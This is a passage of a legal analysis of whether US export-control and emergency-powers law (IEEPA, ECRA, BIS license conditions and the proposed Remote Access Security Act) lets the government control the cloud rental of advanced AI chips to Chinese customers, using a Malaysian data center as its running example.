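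Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the government to freeze the assets of an American charity because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in them, even though the charity held legal title. The government can similarly argue that a foreign customer has an interest in servers that an American company owns.

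The same section lets the President require people to keep records of such transactions and report on them, which makes the identity checks one of the legally safer uses of IEEPA. The proposal's weak point was that providers would have had to ask Americans for information too. A court would probably accept this as an incidental power, because providers could not otherwise tell which customers were foreign.

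### The emergency has to match

The President may use IEEPA only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The powers may be used against that threat but "may not be exercised for any other purpose". Judges rarely question whether a declared emergency is real, but they can ask whether a measure deals with it.

The 2021 order cannot support a general ban on renting chips to Chinese companies because the emergency it relies on concerns hacking and similar attacks. A Chinese retailer that trains a shopping assistant, for example, is not carrying out such an attack. The AI reports that Biden required fitted the emergency only because he limited them to models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

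Other declared emergencies fit better. In August 2001 President Bush declared one over the "unrestricted access of foreign parties" to American goods and technology. He tied his finding to the lapse of the old export statute, which Congress has since replaced with ECRA, though later presidents kept renewing the emergency after ECRA passed. President Biden declared a more closely matching emergency in August 2023, over the progress of countries of concern in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. He used it to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Renting out chips for AI training arguably contributes to the same progress, at least if the models have military uses.

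A President can also declare a new emergency or widen an old one by signing an order. The requirement that measures match the declared emergency would therefore stop Commerce from stretching the 2021 order, but would do little to restrain a President who wanted to act against the renting of AI chips.

### Hosting and the exception for information

Section 1702 also bars the President from regulating certain things "directly or indirectly", including the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format and personal communication that transfers nothing of value.

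Courts relied on these exceptions to block the first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In August 2020 Trump invoked IEEPA against its parent company, ByteDance, and Commerce then listed the transactions it would prohibit, including offering the app in app stores and, from 12 November, providing internet hosting for it in the United States. Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos sued in Philadelphia, and on 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the whole list in *Marland v. Trump*. In *TikTok v. Trump*, in Washington, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban in September and the remaining bans in December.

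The government argued that it was regulating business contracts, such as hosting agreements, rather than the videos. Both judges thought the bans probably regulated informational materials indirectly, because the point of cutting off hosting was to stop Americans from exchanging them on the app. Judge Nichols found that the bans probably also violated the exception for personal communications. These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and Biden withdrew the TikTok order in June 2021 before any appeals court had ruled on them. They are still the nearest precedents for an IEEPA ban on cloud services.

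Renting chips for AI training also involves information, because the customer uploads data and downloads a trained model, which is a file of numbers. A company could argue that a ban on renting indirectly blocks the export of that file. But under the Treasury Department's sanctions regulations, the exception does not protect material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. The Third Circuit appeals court accepted that reading in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), when it upheld the conviction of an engineer who had supplied chemical-industry software to Iran. On that reading, the exception does not cover a model that the rented chips have yet to train. However, the court deferred to Treasury under *Chevron*, and a judge today would have to decide the point independently.

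Renting chips to run a finished chatbot for the public is closer to TikTok's case, because the chatbot's answers are text that people read and a ban on hosting would be meant to stop them from receiving it. An IEEPA measure limited to training, or to customers with military ties, would be much safer legally than one that covered every use of an advanced chip.

The exceptions matter less to a rule under ECRA. Congress kept them in that statute, with a qualification, but they protect the item that someone exports or transfers. A chip is not informational material, so the exceptions do not apply if BIS can show that the chip itself has been transferred.

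### Software that nobody owns

A court has also limited what counts as "property", in a lawsuit brought by six users of Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that makes payments hard to trace by mixing many users' cryptocurrency together. Hackers working for North Korea used it to launder money, and Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, relying in part on the same cyber emergency as the 2021 cloud order.

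In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that Treasury had exceeded its power by sanctioning immutable smart contracts, which are programs whose developers have permanently given up the ability to change or delete them. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own these programs because nobody could stop others from using them. It also rejected Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts or services. They were not contracts because there was no second party to contract with, and they were not services because they were only tools that might be used in a service, with no one performing it. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

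The decision does little to protect chip rental from regulation under IEEPA. An H100 has an owner who can refuse a customer or cut one off, and the rental is an ordinary contract between two companies. A cloud provider could cite the distinction between a tool and a service, but renting out chips is a service that someone performs. The court's method is more useful to challengers. The judges gave "property" its ordinary meaning, citing *Loper Bright*, and said that filling gaps in the 1977 statute was a job for Congress. The Supreme Court also interpreted IEEPA in its 2026 tariff decision, but that dispute concerned a different power.

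### An emergency rule that already covers some cloud contracts

The Justice Department has an IEEPA rule on foreign access to Americans' sensitive data. Biden ordered it in Executive Order 14117 in February 2024, after widening an existing emergency about foreign technology to cover such access. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, under Trump. Latham & Watkins' *Cybersecurity Regulation in Flux* (2025) called this a rare case of continuity between the two administrations.

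The rule limits deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to large collections of Americans' personal data. The threshold depends on the type of data, and is more than 100 people for genetic sequences and more than 10,000 for health records. The rule bans sales of such data to these buyers. It allows employment, investment and vendor agreements, which expressly include cloud computing agreements, if the American side meets set security requirements. For example, an American hospital group that stores patient records with a Chinese-owned cloud company must meet those requirements.

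The rule does not cover most chip rentals, because they give the customer no access to Americans' records. For example, it does not apply when a company in Shenzhen rents American servers and uploads its own data. The rule still shows that the government can use IEEPA to regulate cloud contracts themselves, with conditions that vary by customer and purpose.

The Justice Department also addressed two of the difficulties that a rental rule would face. It defined informational materials as expressive works and excluded technical or functional data. If a court accepted that definition, a trained model would probably fall outside the exception, though the statute's word "information" is broader. The department also prohibited transactions meant to evade its rule, and required Americans who sell covered data to other foreigners to get the buyer's promise not to resell it to a listed country. IEEPA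 does not mention evasion rules or resale promises, but it lets the President issue regulations necessary to exercise his powers, and Treasury has long included similar bans on evasion in its sanctions programs.

### Foreign providers

IEEPA covers acts "by any person, or with respect to any property ...". American cloud companies and their foreign branches are such persons. The President could therefore forbid American providers to rent advanced chips to companies from restricted countries anywhere in the world, if he declared a suitable emergency and the ban did not fall under the statute's exceptions. It is less certain that he could apply the ban to the providers' foreign subsidiaries. The Iran sanctions have covered foreign subsidiaries since 2012, but Congress had passed a law requiring it.

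The Malaysian company is not a person subject to American jurisdiction, so the government would have to argue that its chips are property subject to that jurisdiction because of their American design. The government could cite the years when the EAR rested on IEEPA and included controls on foreigners who reexported American goods. But those controls covered shipments and transfers, whereas a ban on renting would regulate how a Malaysian owner uses its own machines in Malaysia. Section 1702 does include the word "use", so the argument would depend on whether the United States has jurisdiction over the chips.

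The government could also pressure foreign providers without claiming jurisdiction over them. IEEPA makes it unlawful to "cause" a violation by someone else. In 2017 a Singapore company, CSE TransTel, and its parent agreed to pay Treasury about $12 million because dollar payments for work in Iran had passed through American banks. If the President barred Americans from handling payments for prohibited rentals, a Malaysian provider that billed in dollars would run the same risk, though it could reduce that risk by billing in another currency.

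Treasury can also freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warned data center companies that Americans who support certain activities may already need a Treasury license. Losing American suppliers could put a provider that depends on Nvidia's chips and support out of business. But Treasury would have to name companies one at a time, with evidence against each that meets the terms of a sanctions order, and listing one provider would not make renting unlawful for others.

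## Controlling cloud use through conditions on chip licenses

BIS does not have to decide whether renting out a chip is an export if it can set terms when the chip is sold. BIS clearly may require a license to send an advanced chip abroad. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(5), the Secretary may also impose "conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" with respect to licenses. One such condition could bar the buyer from renting the chip's computing power to certain customers. A buyer who accepts the license and breaks the condition violates ECRA, which forbids conduct contrary to a license as well as exporting without one.

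BIS has used this method before on a small scale. The license exception in its 2009 advisory opinion barred nationals of five countries from using exported computers "computationally", even though BIS thought the rental service was outside the EAR. The method fails when a sale needs no license. The Malaysian company that bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 didn't need one, so BIS could not attach a condition. In January 2025 BIS tried to solve this problem by requiring a license everywhere.

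### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies had until 15 May to comply. The rule required a license to send chips in the stricter category, 3A090.a, to any country. BIS argued that thieves or smugglers might divert chips and AI models from anywhere, even from a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. It also cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

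BIS also created exceptions and bulk authorizations, so many buyers would never have applied for an individual license. It attached most of its terms on cloud use to these exceptions and authorizations. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), treated buyers differently according to where they were based and how much they bought.

Companies based in the United States or 18 favored places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips in those places without a license, but the buyer had to promise in writing not to rent the chips to companies based elsewhere for training the most advanced models. A Japanese data center would therefore have needed BIS's permission to train such a model for an Indian company as well as a Chinese one.

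Buyers elsewhere, other than restricted-country companies, could each import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, enough to cover the thousand chips in Malaysia. The buyer had to promise not to divert the chips to any use or user that the EAR already prohibited, but it promised nothing about ordinary cloud customers, so the Malaysian company could still have rented its chips to a Chinese retailer for three months.

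Bigger buyers outside the favored group could apply for licenses under a ceiling of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. They could instead ask BIS to approve them as a "validated end user", which would let suppliers ship chips to their data centers without individual licenses. A company approved for one country could have the computing power of about 40,000 H100s there in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027.

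BIS put its strictest cloud terms in these data center authorizations. The approved company could not train the most advanced models as a service for companies from outside the favored group. It could rent out chips for running finished models, and BIS undertook not to forbid this unless the same restriction applied to data centers in the United States. The company also had to:

- report its chips to BIS twice a year and let officials review its records;
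- meet a security standard that the US government uses for its own sensitive cloud systems;
- keep windows out of the rooms that held the servers;
- cut its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies.

A company with approval for a single country also had to give BIS a list of its customers.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights or a published model was just as capable. BIS claimed jurisdiction over such weights even if a company produced them abroad, as long as it used chips under American export controls. Renting the chips would still have been lawful in itself, but the customer might have needed a license to send the model's weights to its own country. BIS warned providers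 that they could be aiding a violation if they did not ask about the customer's plans.

A control on weights was more open to legal challenge than a control on chips, because ECRA keeps IEEPA's exception for information, which might protect a file of weights. In any case, the three-month job in Malaysia was far too small for the control on weights to cover.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

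On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce published BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Despite the title, BIS only told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO, the Comptroller General, whether the announcement was itself a rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), the Comptroller General concluded that it was. This mattered because an agency must send a new rule to Congress, which can vote it down, before the rule can take effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO reasoned that the instruction applied to every regulated company from then on and suspended their licensing and reporting duties. Commerce had also boasted of the effect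 on "the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to describe the instruction as purely internal. GAO did not rule on the planned repeal, because Commerce had not yet carried it out.

GAO's opinion did not require BIS to enforce the rule, and BIS did not change its position. Pillsbury warned that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. But BIS would have found it very hard to punish a company for relying on its announcement.

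Non-enforcement also left a gap that BIS probably did not intend. Since 2023, a separate provision had required a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Diffusion Rule narrowed that provision to the weaker chips in category 3A090.b, because the rule's own worldwide license requirement would cover the stronger ones. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, the text no longer clearly barred sellers from sending H100s to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia.

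BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 said that such sales did need a license, but allowed companies to keep operating chips they had already bought. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors stricter controls, inferred that American companies had been selling to these subsidiaries and blamed Commerce for partially suspending its own controls (FDD 2026). The drafting of the regulations gives that criticism some support.

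BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that directly restricts remote access (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). No court ever considered the rule's terms on cloud use.

### The H200 rule for China

In January 2026 BIS used license conditions for the opposite purpose, to let some chips into China. The new case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, but only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license to sell the same chips to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

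An exporter who wants this more favorable review must certify a long list of facts. Several of them concern people who will never own the chips:

- The buyer must explain how it screens its cloud customers, and no military, military-intelligence or blacklisted user may have remote access.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is based there.
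- A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to a user that the license application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

Law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes this as extending the rules to cloud services "through license conditions on exported hardware", and counts all customers tied to the eight places as restricted. The text is less strict for ordinary customers. A Chinese cloud company may rent its H200s to a retailer in Shanghai if the retailer is on the list. A customer that the cloud company finds after it gets the license could train a model, but the condition on weights would prevent the customer from taking the model away without BIS's approval.

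Other conditions concern the chips themselves. A U.S.-based laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must confirm, in the United States, that each shipment performs as the exporter described. It may test a sample. The exporter must also show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount sold for use in the United States, measured by aggregate TPP.

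BIS linked the cap to national security by saying that China's computing capability should not exceed that of the United States. It based its authority on section 4813 as a whole, including the catch-all in paragraph (16), and did not separately defend the conditions on cloud customers. It may not have needed to, since a seller who dislikes the conditions can choose not to apply and be no worse off than before, when BIS would probably have refused it a license.

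BIS will find it much harder to check that buyers keep these promises. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data center in China, and a list of customers is only as reliable as the buyer who supplies it. The conditions also apply to fewer new sales than BIS expected when it predicted 100 extra applications a year. In late 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

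### Chips that report their location

BIS could also require the hardware to help with enforcement. The feature that Congress has debated most is location verification, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip returns an answer that only that chip could have produced. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time it takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

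maximum distance = (response time × speed of light) ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a signal from a server in Singapore makes the round trip to a chip in two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, so it could be in southern Malaysia. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

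This would help catch smugglers but do little about renting. Location checks would correctly place the H100s in the Malaysian data center, even while engineers in Shenzhen used them. A mechanism to control remote access would have to identify the customer or the workload, which is far more intrusive.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of chip monitoring compulsory. The version introduced in May 2025, which TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes, would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exported, reexported or transferred them. Exporters would also have had to report violations, such as disabled tracking, to BIS. The bill allowed software, firmware, hardware and physical security mechanisms, according to the definition reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). An August 2025 amendment,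 published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year and kept a reporting duty for license holders.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and it allowed their existing security practices to count. In the committee's announcement, supporters still described it as a location-verification bill.

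Eastland reports that in early December 2026 leaders of the relevant committees agreed to put the bill into the annual defense authorization act. The bill would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defense act, though it has passed one every year for decades. Nvidia and other companies had earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. In the week of the agreement, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's software, which can report where its chips are.

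BIS could probably demand location verification today for any chip that needs a license. Besides setting license conditions, it can require "measures for compliance" under paragraph (7) of section 4813(a) and, to make enforcement easier, identification of controlled items "to the extent feasible" under paragraph (9). The Diffusion Rule had already called for some data center companies to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, and suggested that one way was to measure how long signals take to reach nearby servers. Since 19 November 2026, certain advanced chips have needed a license for Malaysia, so BIS could now impose such a condition on a new shipment there.

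For chips that need no license, BIS would have to order manufacturers to build in location reporting. Paragraph (9) might support a serial number requirement, but location reporting does more than identify a chip, and courts have resisted agencies that regulated the design of devices without express authority. The Chip Security Act would remove the doubt about BIS's authority. It could also limit BIS if Congress enacts a version that lets companies choose the mechanism, because a company could then argue that BIS may not require tracking.

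### How far a condition may go

The usual argument for broad license conditions is that an agency that may refuse permission may also grant it with conditions. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Southern Pacific v. Olympian Dredging* (1922), a case about federal approval of a railroad bridge, where it called the power to attach conditions a "lesser power". On this view, if BIS may keep a chip out of a country, it could attach almost any condition to a license to export the chip there.

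The Court has since put limits on the argument in other settings. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The agency could have refused the permit in order to protect the view of the ocean from the road, but a path along the beach would not protect that view. The Court held that the condition had to serve the same purpose as a refusal. *Nollan* concerned the constitutional protection of private property, so it does not directly govern export licenses.

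ECRA leads to a similar test. Congress required the licensing procedure to carry out the policies in section 4811 and the requirements in section 4812(b), which mostly concern national security, foreign policy and American technological strength. A condition on remote users easily meets this test. If BIS may refuse to license H200 exports to China because the military might use the chips, it may also make a license conditional on the buyer keeping military users off them. This holds even if renting out the chips is not an export, because the condition governs what happens to the exported chip and addresses the reason for controlling it.

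Terms about weights are less directly connected to the chip because they govern something the customer made with it, but they address the same danger, that a hostile military will benefit from the chip's computing power. The 50 percent cap is less closely related to that danger, although section 4812(b) also directs the President to maintain American leadership in technology.

Some proposed terms have had almost nothing to do with how anyone uses a chip. A draft rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 would have required foreign operators of the largest AI clusters to invest in data centers in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent at home. The government could defend such terms as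 strengthening the American industrial base, another goal in section 4812(b). But that reasoning would justify nearly any payment to an American company, and a court might well ask how the investment reduces any danger from the exported chips.

### The ban on license fees

Congress did set one explicit limit in 50 U.S.C. § 4815(c), which provides that "no fee may be charged" in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The ban became important when the government asked for a share of chip sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licenses. When President Trump announced in December that he would allow H200 sales, he wrote that 25 percent would be paid to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*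 (2026).

The ban seems better read as covering a share of revenue. The words "in connection with" are broad, and if BIS would have refused the license without the promise of payment, the payment is connected with its consideration of the application. Otherwise, BIS could not charge an applicant $100 for processing a form but could charge billions for approving the license. The government can argue that the ban covers only charges for handling paperwork, because a share of revenue falls due after BIS has approved the license and the chips have been sold, and does not pay for any step in the process.

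The administration later chose a different legal route for the H200. According to Morrison Foerster, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on these chips on 14 January 2026 under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, exempting chips that support the American supply chain. The license conditions make the tariff hard to avoid. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the favorable review covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips there. Chips bound for China therefore have to enter the United States first, and the importer pays the tariff.

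A tariff is not a license fee, so this arrangement probably complies with section 4815(c). It could still conflict with the Constitution, which forbids Congress to tax exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported goods because it was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect the cost of any service. A challenger could argue that a tariff on chips that enter the country only to be tested and sent to China is in effect an export tax. The government would answer that the chips are imports when they arrive, even if their owner plans to export them.

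## The bill that would give BIS express power over remote access

A license condition binds only a buyer who needs a license, and the Malaysian company bought its H100s without one. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would give BIS power over the rental itself. It would make remote access a fourth activity that ECRA controls, alongside export, reexport and in-country transfer.

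### Progress through Congress

The House of Representatives passed an earlier version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. That version also covered remote use of quantum computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

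Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, in December 2025. In early December 2026 both bills were still with the Senate Banking Committee.

In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) published a coalition letter asking Congress to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization act. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* lists the chip bills that senators chose in July, which do not include the Remote Access Security Act.

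One of the chosen bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, deals with remote access. The July version would require Commerce to certify, before licensing certain chips, that the exports would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). That certification concerns new sales, so it would give BIS no power over chips already in Malaysia. The final wording may go further, since Eastland reports that committee leaders have cleared the bill for the defense act with provisions, backed by McCormick, targeting Chinese AI companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. The negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December.

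Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both versions of the bill had Democratic sponsors, so the change of majority need not prevent its reintroduction.

### What the House text covers

The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as access to an item under American jurisdiction "by a foreign person through a network connection", from a place other than where the item is. The definition covers access only if it is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent" and the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

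A negligent user is one who did not know that the service ran on a controlled chip but should have known. This standard is milder than the rule for shipments, under which BIS can fine an exporter who ships without a license by innocent mistake. A federal appeals court accepted that position under the earlier export statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Under the House bill, a blameless user would not be engaged in "remote access." For crimes, the bill keeps ECRA's existing standard of willfulness.

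The four adjectives describe the foreign customer's access, so the definition, read literally, depends on what the customer knew or should have known. The provider, however, is usually better placed to know which chips it is renting out. BIS would probably have to set the provider's standard of knowledge by regulation.

In the House text, "foreign person" covers a bank in Frankfurt as well as a developer in Shenzhen. During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition was limited to persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but that is the Senate's definition. The House definition would probably not cover a Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group, because ECRA treats a company formed under American law as American.

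The finding of serious risk is the main limit on this breadth. It concerns the use of an item, so a single finding about the H100 would probably cover all its foreign users. Section 4812 requires the President to control the activities it lists, and the bill would add remote access to that list. But no use of a chip would count as remote access until the Secretary made the finding, so the Secretary would decide whether the President had a duty to control it.

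### A fourth activity throughout ECRA

Lawler's bill would add remote access to ECRA's statement of policy, the President's powers in section 4812, the Secretary's tasks in section 4813, the licensing procedure and the penalties. BIS could therefore require licenses for remote access, attach conditions to those licenses and prohibit unauthorized access. It could also notify a single company that it needs a license without writing a general rule.

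In several places the drafters replaced "export controls" with "controls", evidently because they thought a control on remote access would not be an export control. They also did not change the definition of in-country transfer, although they could have added new remote users to it.

The House and Senate texts differ on whose conduct the President controls. The House's main grant covers the customer's use of remote access ("by a foreign person"), while the Senate's covers the provider's conduct ("the provision of remote access"). But the House bill also mentions those who provide access in its amendments on licensing and penalties, so a provider would probably need a license under either text. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* concludes that BIS could bring cases against both American and foreign parties.

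BIS would have to write regulations specifying which chips, customers and uses need a license, because the bill itself would not prohibit any rental. Both versions would require Commerce to keep Congress informed of planned regulations, including their likely economic effect. The House version adds that BIS would not need approval from the congressional committees.

### The narrower Senate text

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) limits the same idea in almost every respect:

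| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under American export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Means of access | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
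| Risk | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | Permanent | Ten years |

The Senate text's examples of a serious risk include training a model that makes it much easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction, using tools built for offensive hacking, and conducting surveillance meant to undermine human rights. The words "such as" introduce the examples, so the Secretary could rely on other risks. But a provider could argue that "has demonstrated" requires evidence of something that has already happened, whereas the House's "could pose" would allow a forecast.

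The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but objects to the Senate's definition of cloud services. The Senate uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer installs its own software, including the operating system. With "platform as a service", the provider runs the underlying system and the customer brings only its programs and data. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that a company could train the same model on the same chips through platform as a service and fall outside the bill.

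This criticism seems right. The Malaysian company could install the operating system and training tools itself, sell the result as a platform, and rent out its H100s much as before. IAPS proposes adding platforms, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The gap could matter a good deal. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies may rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which it estimates would increase China's supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent.

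IAPS also warns about the breadth of the House text, which seems to cover software as a service, meaning finished programs that customers use over the internet. If it does, BIS could control foreigners' use of American AI models as well as chips. The Commerce Secretary has already sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. The letter relied on the controls for military-intelligence users and left unclear whether using a model online counted as an export. Anthropic responded by shutting off access. The House bill would give BIS a firmer basis for such an order, though few speakers in the January debate mentioned anything beyond chips and cloud computing.

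### The Malaysian data center under each version

Under the House text, the three-month rental counts as remote access once the Secretary has made a finding about the H100. The chips are under American jurisdiction, and the engineers in Shenzhen are foreign persons who purposely use them over a network. BIS would not have to show that a chip had moved, that its end user had changed, or what the seller intended at the time of shipment, because the bill regulates access when it happens. A regulation could therefore require a license for new rentals of chips the company bought lawfully in 2024. The bill would not affect the legality of rentals that ended before the regulation took effect.

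The Senate text also covers the rental if the customer rents raw computing power, because the H100 is on the Commerce Control List and the customer has its headquarters in China. It is less clear whether the text covers a Chinese retailer that trains only a shopping assistant. BIS could control that training if the Secretary's finding can be about the H100 in general, but not if it must be about the particular use, because a shopping assistant poses none of the risks that the bill describes. The phrase "the use of the item" fits the general reading better, but the bill's examples all describe dangerous uses, and a provider would rely on them to argue for the narrower reading.

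### Asking for a power already held

Opponents of BIS's power can argue that BIS would not have asked Congress for this power if it already had it. WilmerHale says that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. Two of the bill's sponsors also described a gap in existing law. Lawler told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", and McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license". Baumgartner said the bill would, for example, allow BIS to require a license when a Chinese firm rents a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center, which is almost exactly the Malaysian case.

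Other supporters were more careful. In the House debate, Representative Gabe Amo said only that the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access, and the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) used similar words about ECRA. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told senators in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) that the bill "extends existing export control authority" and would explicitly authorize BIS to act. Representative John Moolenaar, a cosponsor of the bill, later welcomed the rule that BIS issued without the bill, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

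Opponents' best precedent is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration had said for decades that it could not regulate cigarettes as customarily marketed, then claimed the power in 1996. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that it did not have it. Like BIS, the FDA had reversed a long-standing denial of authority, and Congress had also rejected bills that would have granted the power. But the majority said it was not relying on those bills. It relied on six tobacco laws that Congress had passed while the FDA was denying its authority. Congress has passed no comparable set of laws about cloud computing.

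The Court gave unpassed bills more weight in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), about a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. It counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar programs against the Environmental Protection Agency. But the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act twice, the second time by a wide margin, and the Senate has not voted it down. If the votes show anything about Congress's wishes, they show that most House members want BIS to have this power.

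BIS can rely on *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990). The Corporation, a federal agency that insures pensions, had ordered the steel company LTV to take back responsibility for its pension plans. LTV argued that the agency lacked the power, partly because Congress had considered a provision on the subject in 1987 but did not enact it. The Court called a proposal that does not become law a particularly dangerous basis for interpreting an earlier statute. It said that a failure to enact a proposal supports several inferences, "including the inference that the existing legislation already incorporated the offered change."

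BIS had reasons to want this bill even if its reading of in-country transfer is correct. That term cannot cover a Chinese company in Shenzhen that remotely uses chips in Virginia, because the chips are not in a foreign country. The House bill would cover it. An agency may also prefer a clear statute to years of litigation over an unclear one. BIS's support therefore shows only that it wanted more power or more certainty, and is not an admission that it had no power over rentals abroad.

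A court should give the unpassed bill little weight. The court has to interpret what Congress enacted in 2018, and the members who spoke in 2026 had no special knowledge of that law. The bill's wording weakens BIS's case slightly more than the speeches do, because it treats remote access and in-country transfer as separate. The advisory opinions are better evidence of what BIS thought its powers were.

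If the bill were enacted, BIS could base new regulations on express statutory authority. But courts presume that an amendment has a real effect (*Stone v. INS*, 1995), so a company facing a penalty for a rental from before the act could argue that Congress would not have added the power in 2027 if BIS had held it since 2018. Congress could prevent this by stating that the act leaves existing authority unchanged, but neither version of the bill does so.

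Because the Senate version would grant BIS power over IaaS for customers tied to four countries, it could also lead a court to infer that BIS has no power over other services, or over customers from Belarus or Venezuela, which the EAR treat as restricted countries.

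## Court decisions on stopping evasion without express words

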